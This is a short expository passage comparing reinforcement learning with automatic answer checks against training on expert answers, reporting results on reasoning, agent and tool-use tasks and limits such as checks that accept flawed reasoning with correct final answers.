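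In Cai and colleagues' experiments, training with an automatic check outperformed every method that learned from expert answers. It led IRL by 3 points on Countdown and by 7 to 10 on DeepMath, depending on model size. But the check could not be used for poetry, and they expect the same difficulty with analytical writing and open-ended research. Even on the checkable tasks, the models had already learned from examples, since all of them had been instruction-tuned before the experiments began.

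The advantage is less clear for agents. On the shop task, reinforcement learning and single-step comparisons did about equally well, but each training step took more than eight times as long with reinforcement learning, because the agent had to serve new simulated customers throughout. On the tool-use test, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 88.6 per cent with reinforcement learning and 94.1 per cent with single-step comparisons. Chen and Yuille found that the four attempts in a group were often all correct or all wrong, which left nothing to learn from. Ties caused a similar problem in the Atari games where agents almost never scored.

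A check on the final answer also passes faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their training sets, where a chain of reasoning counts as good if its answer matches the expert's.
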